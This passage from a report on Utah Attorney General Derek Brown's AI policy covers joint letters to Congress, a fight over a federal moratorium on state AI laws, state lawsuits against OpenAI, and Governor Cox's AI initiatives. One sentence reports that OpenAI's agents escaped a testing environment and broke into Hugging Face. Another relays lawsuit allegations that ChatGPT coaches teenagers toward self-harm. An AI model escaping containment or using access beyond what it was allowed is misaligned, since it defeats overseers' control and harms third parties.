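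Earlier that year, Brown and Jackson had joined other attorneys general in asking AI companies to stop their assistants from having inappropriate conversations with children. They had also pressed search engines, banks and payment companies to act against people who profit from sexual deepfakes made without the subject's consent.

### Letters to Congress and the suits against OpenAI

Brown's other main activity on AI has been defending states' power to regulate it. In May 2025 Utah signed a joint letter opposing a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, which was then part of the federal budget bill. Congress dropped the moratorium from the bill.

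Utah took a larger part when the idea of a federal ban on state AI laws returned that autumn. On 25 November, 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose it. They said that AI offered great benefits but also brought scams, deepfakes and harmful conversations with children and older people, and that states needed to be able to respond (NAAG, 2025). New York's Letitia James led the effort with her counterparts in North Carolina, Utah and New Hampshire (Insurance Journal, 2025).

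Signing a joint letter shows only that an attorney general agrees with it. Brown helped lead this one, which is better evidence of commitment. Doing so was politically difficult because it put him at odds with a Republican administration. It also put him at odds with OpenAI, which had become his partner twelve days earlier and wanted national standards instead of differing state rules. The position fit his long-standing complaint about federal power at least as well as it fit his concern for children.

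Utah did not join the next large appeal. On 24 September 2026, 26 attorneys general urged Congress to regulate AI development immediately, after OpenAI's agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026), from the Illinois Attorney General's Office, lists the signatories, including North Carolina. They asked for federal oversight of safety testing, a government-led response to incidents and international cooperation to pace AI development. They also asked Congress to leave state laws in place, but Brown had supported that a year earlier, so it is unlikely to have kept him from signing. He may have stayed out because the other requests went well beyond the consumer and child-safety measures he had backed.

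Utah was not among the eight states that sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) lists the plaintiffs as Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Each sued in its own state court, as Utah had done with Snap. They allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and coaches users, including teenagers, to harm themselves and others. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users.

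Of the eight states that sued OpenAI, all but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, so party does not explain Utah's absence. Utah's partnership with OpenAI might, but most states did not sue, including many with no such partnership. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) describes the suits as extending the states' scrutiny from social media to AI. Utah had taken that step more than a year earlier in its case against Snap.

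### How much of the agenda was Brown's

Governor Cox and the Department of Commerce began the state's child online safety policy two years before Brown took office. At a press conference in January 2023, Cox linked legal action against social media companies to age verification, which he called "an absolute necessity". The Division of Consumer Protection then investigated, became the plaintiff and referred Snap's alleged privacy violations to the attorney general. Brown could have slowed these cases but chose to expand them.

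His office had more control over the privacy claims against Snap, which include the allegations about My AI and OpenAI, because only the attorney general can enforce the Utah Consumer Privacy Act. Even there, the Division had identified the problem and asked the office to act.

Much of Utah's broader AI policy is made outside the attorney general's office. The state created an Office of AI Policy in 2024, and Margaret Busse, who heads the Department of Commerce, oversees that office with its director, Zach Boyd. Banta explains in *Utah is studying AI in the wild today* (2026) that companies can ask the office for temporary relief from particular rules while they test a product under supervision, and that officials use the results to decide what regulation is needed. Legislators have proposals too, such as Representative Doug Fiefia's HB 438, a 2026 bill on companion chatbots. It includes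 a requirement to tell users that they are not talking to a human, according to KSL's *Who is responsible when AI causes harm?* (2026).

Cox has also been the more prominent voice on advanced AI. In December 2025 he launched a "Pro-Human" initiative to judge each decision about AI by whether it serves people and helps them flourish. Gehrke (2026) reported in *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection* that Cox called on Congress in September 2026 to set guardrails for advanced models, including whistleblower protection and mandatory safety reports. President Trump was calling such concerns a "HOAX" at the time. Brown's absence from the attorneys general's letter that month therefore did not mean that Utah's leaders opposed federal rules.

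The work most clearly attributable to Brown is the task force he started with Jackson and the November 2025 letter he helped lead, both joint efforts with other states. Both date from the same two weeks, and it is hard to find a comparable AI initiative from him in the following year.
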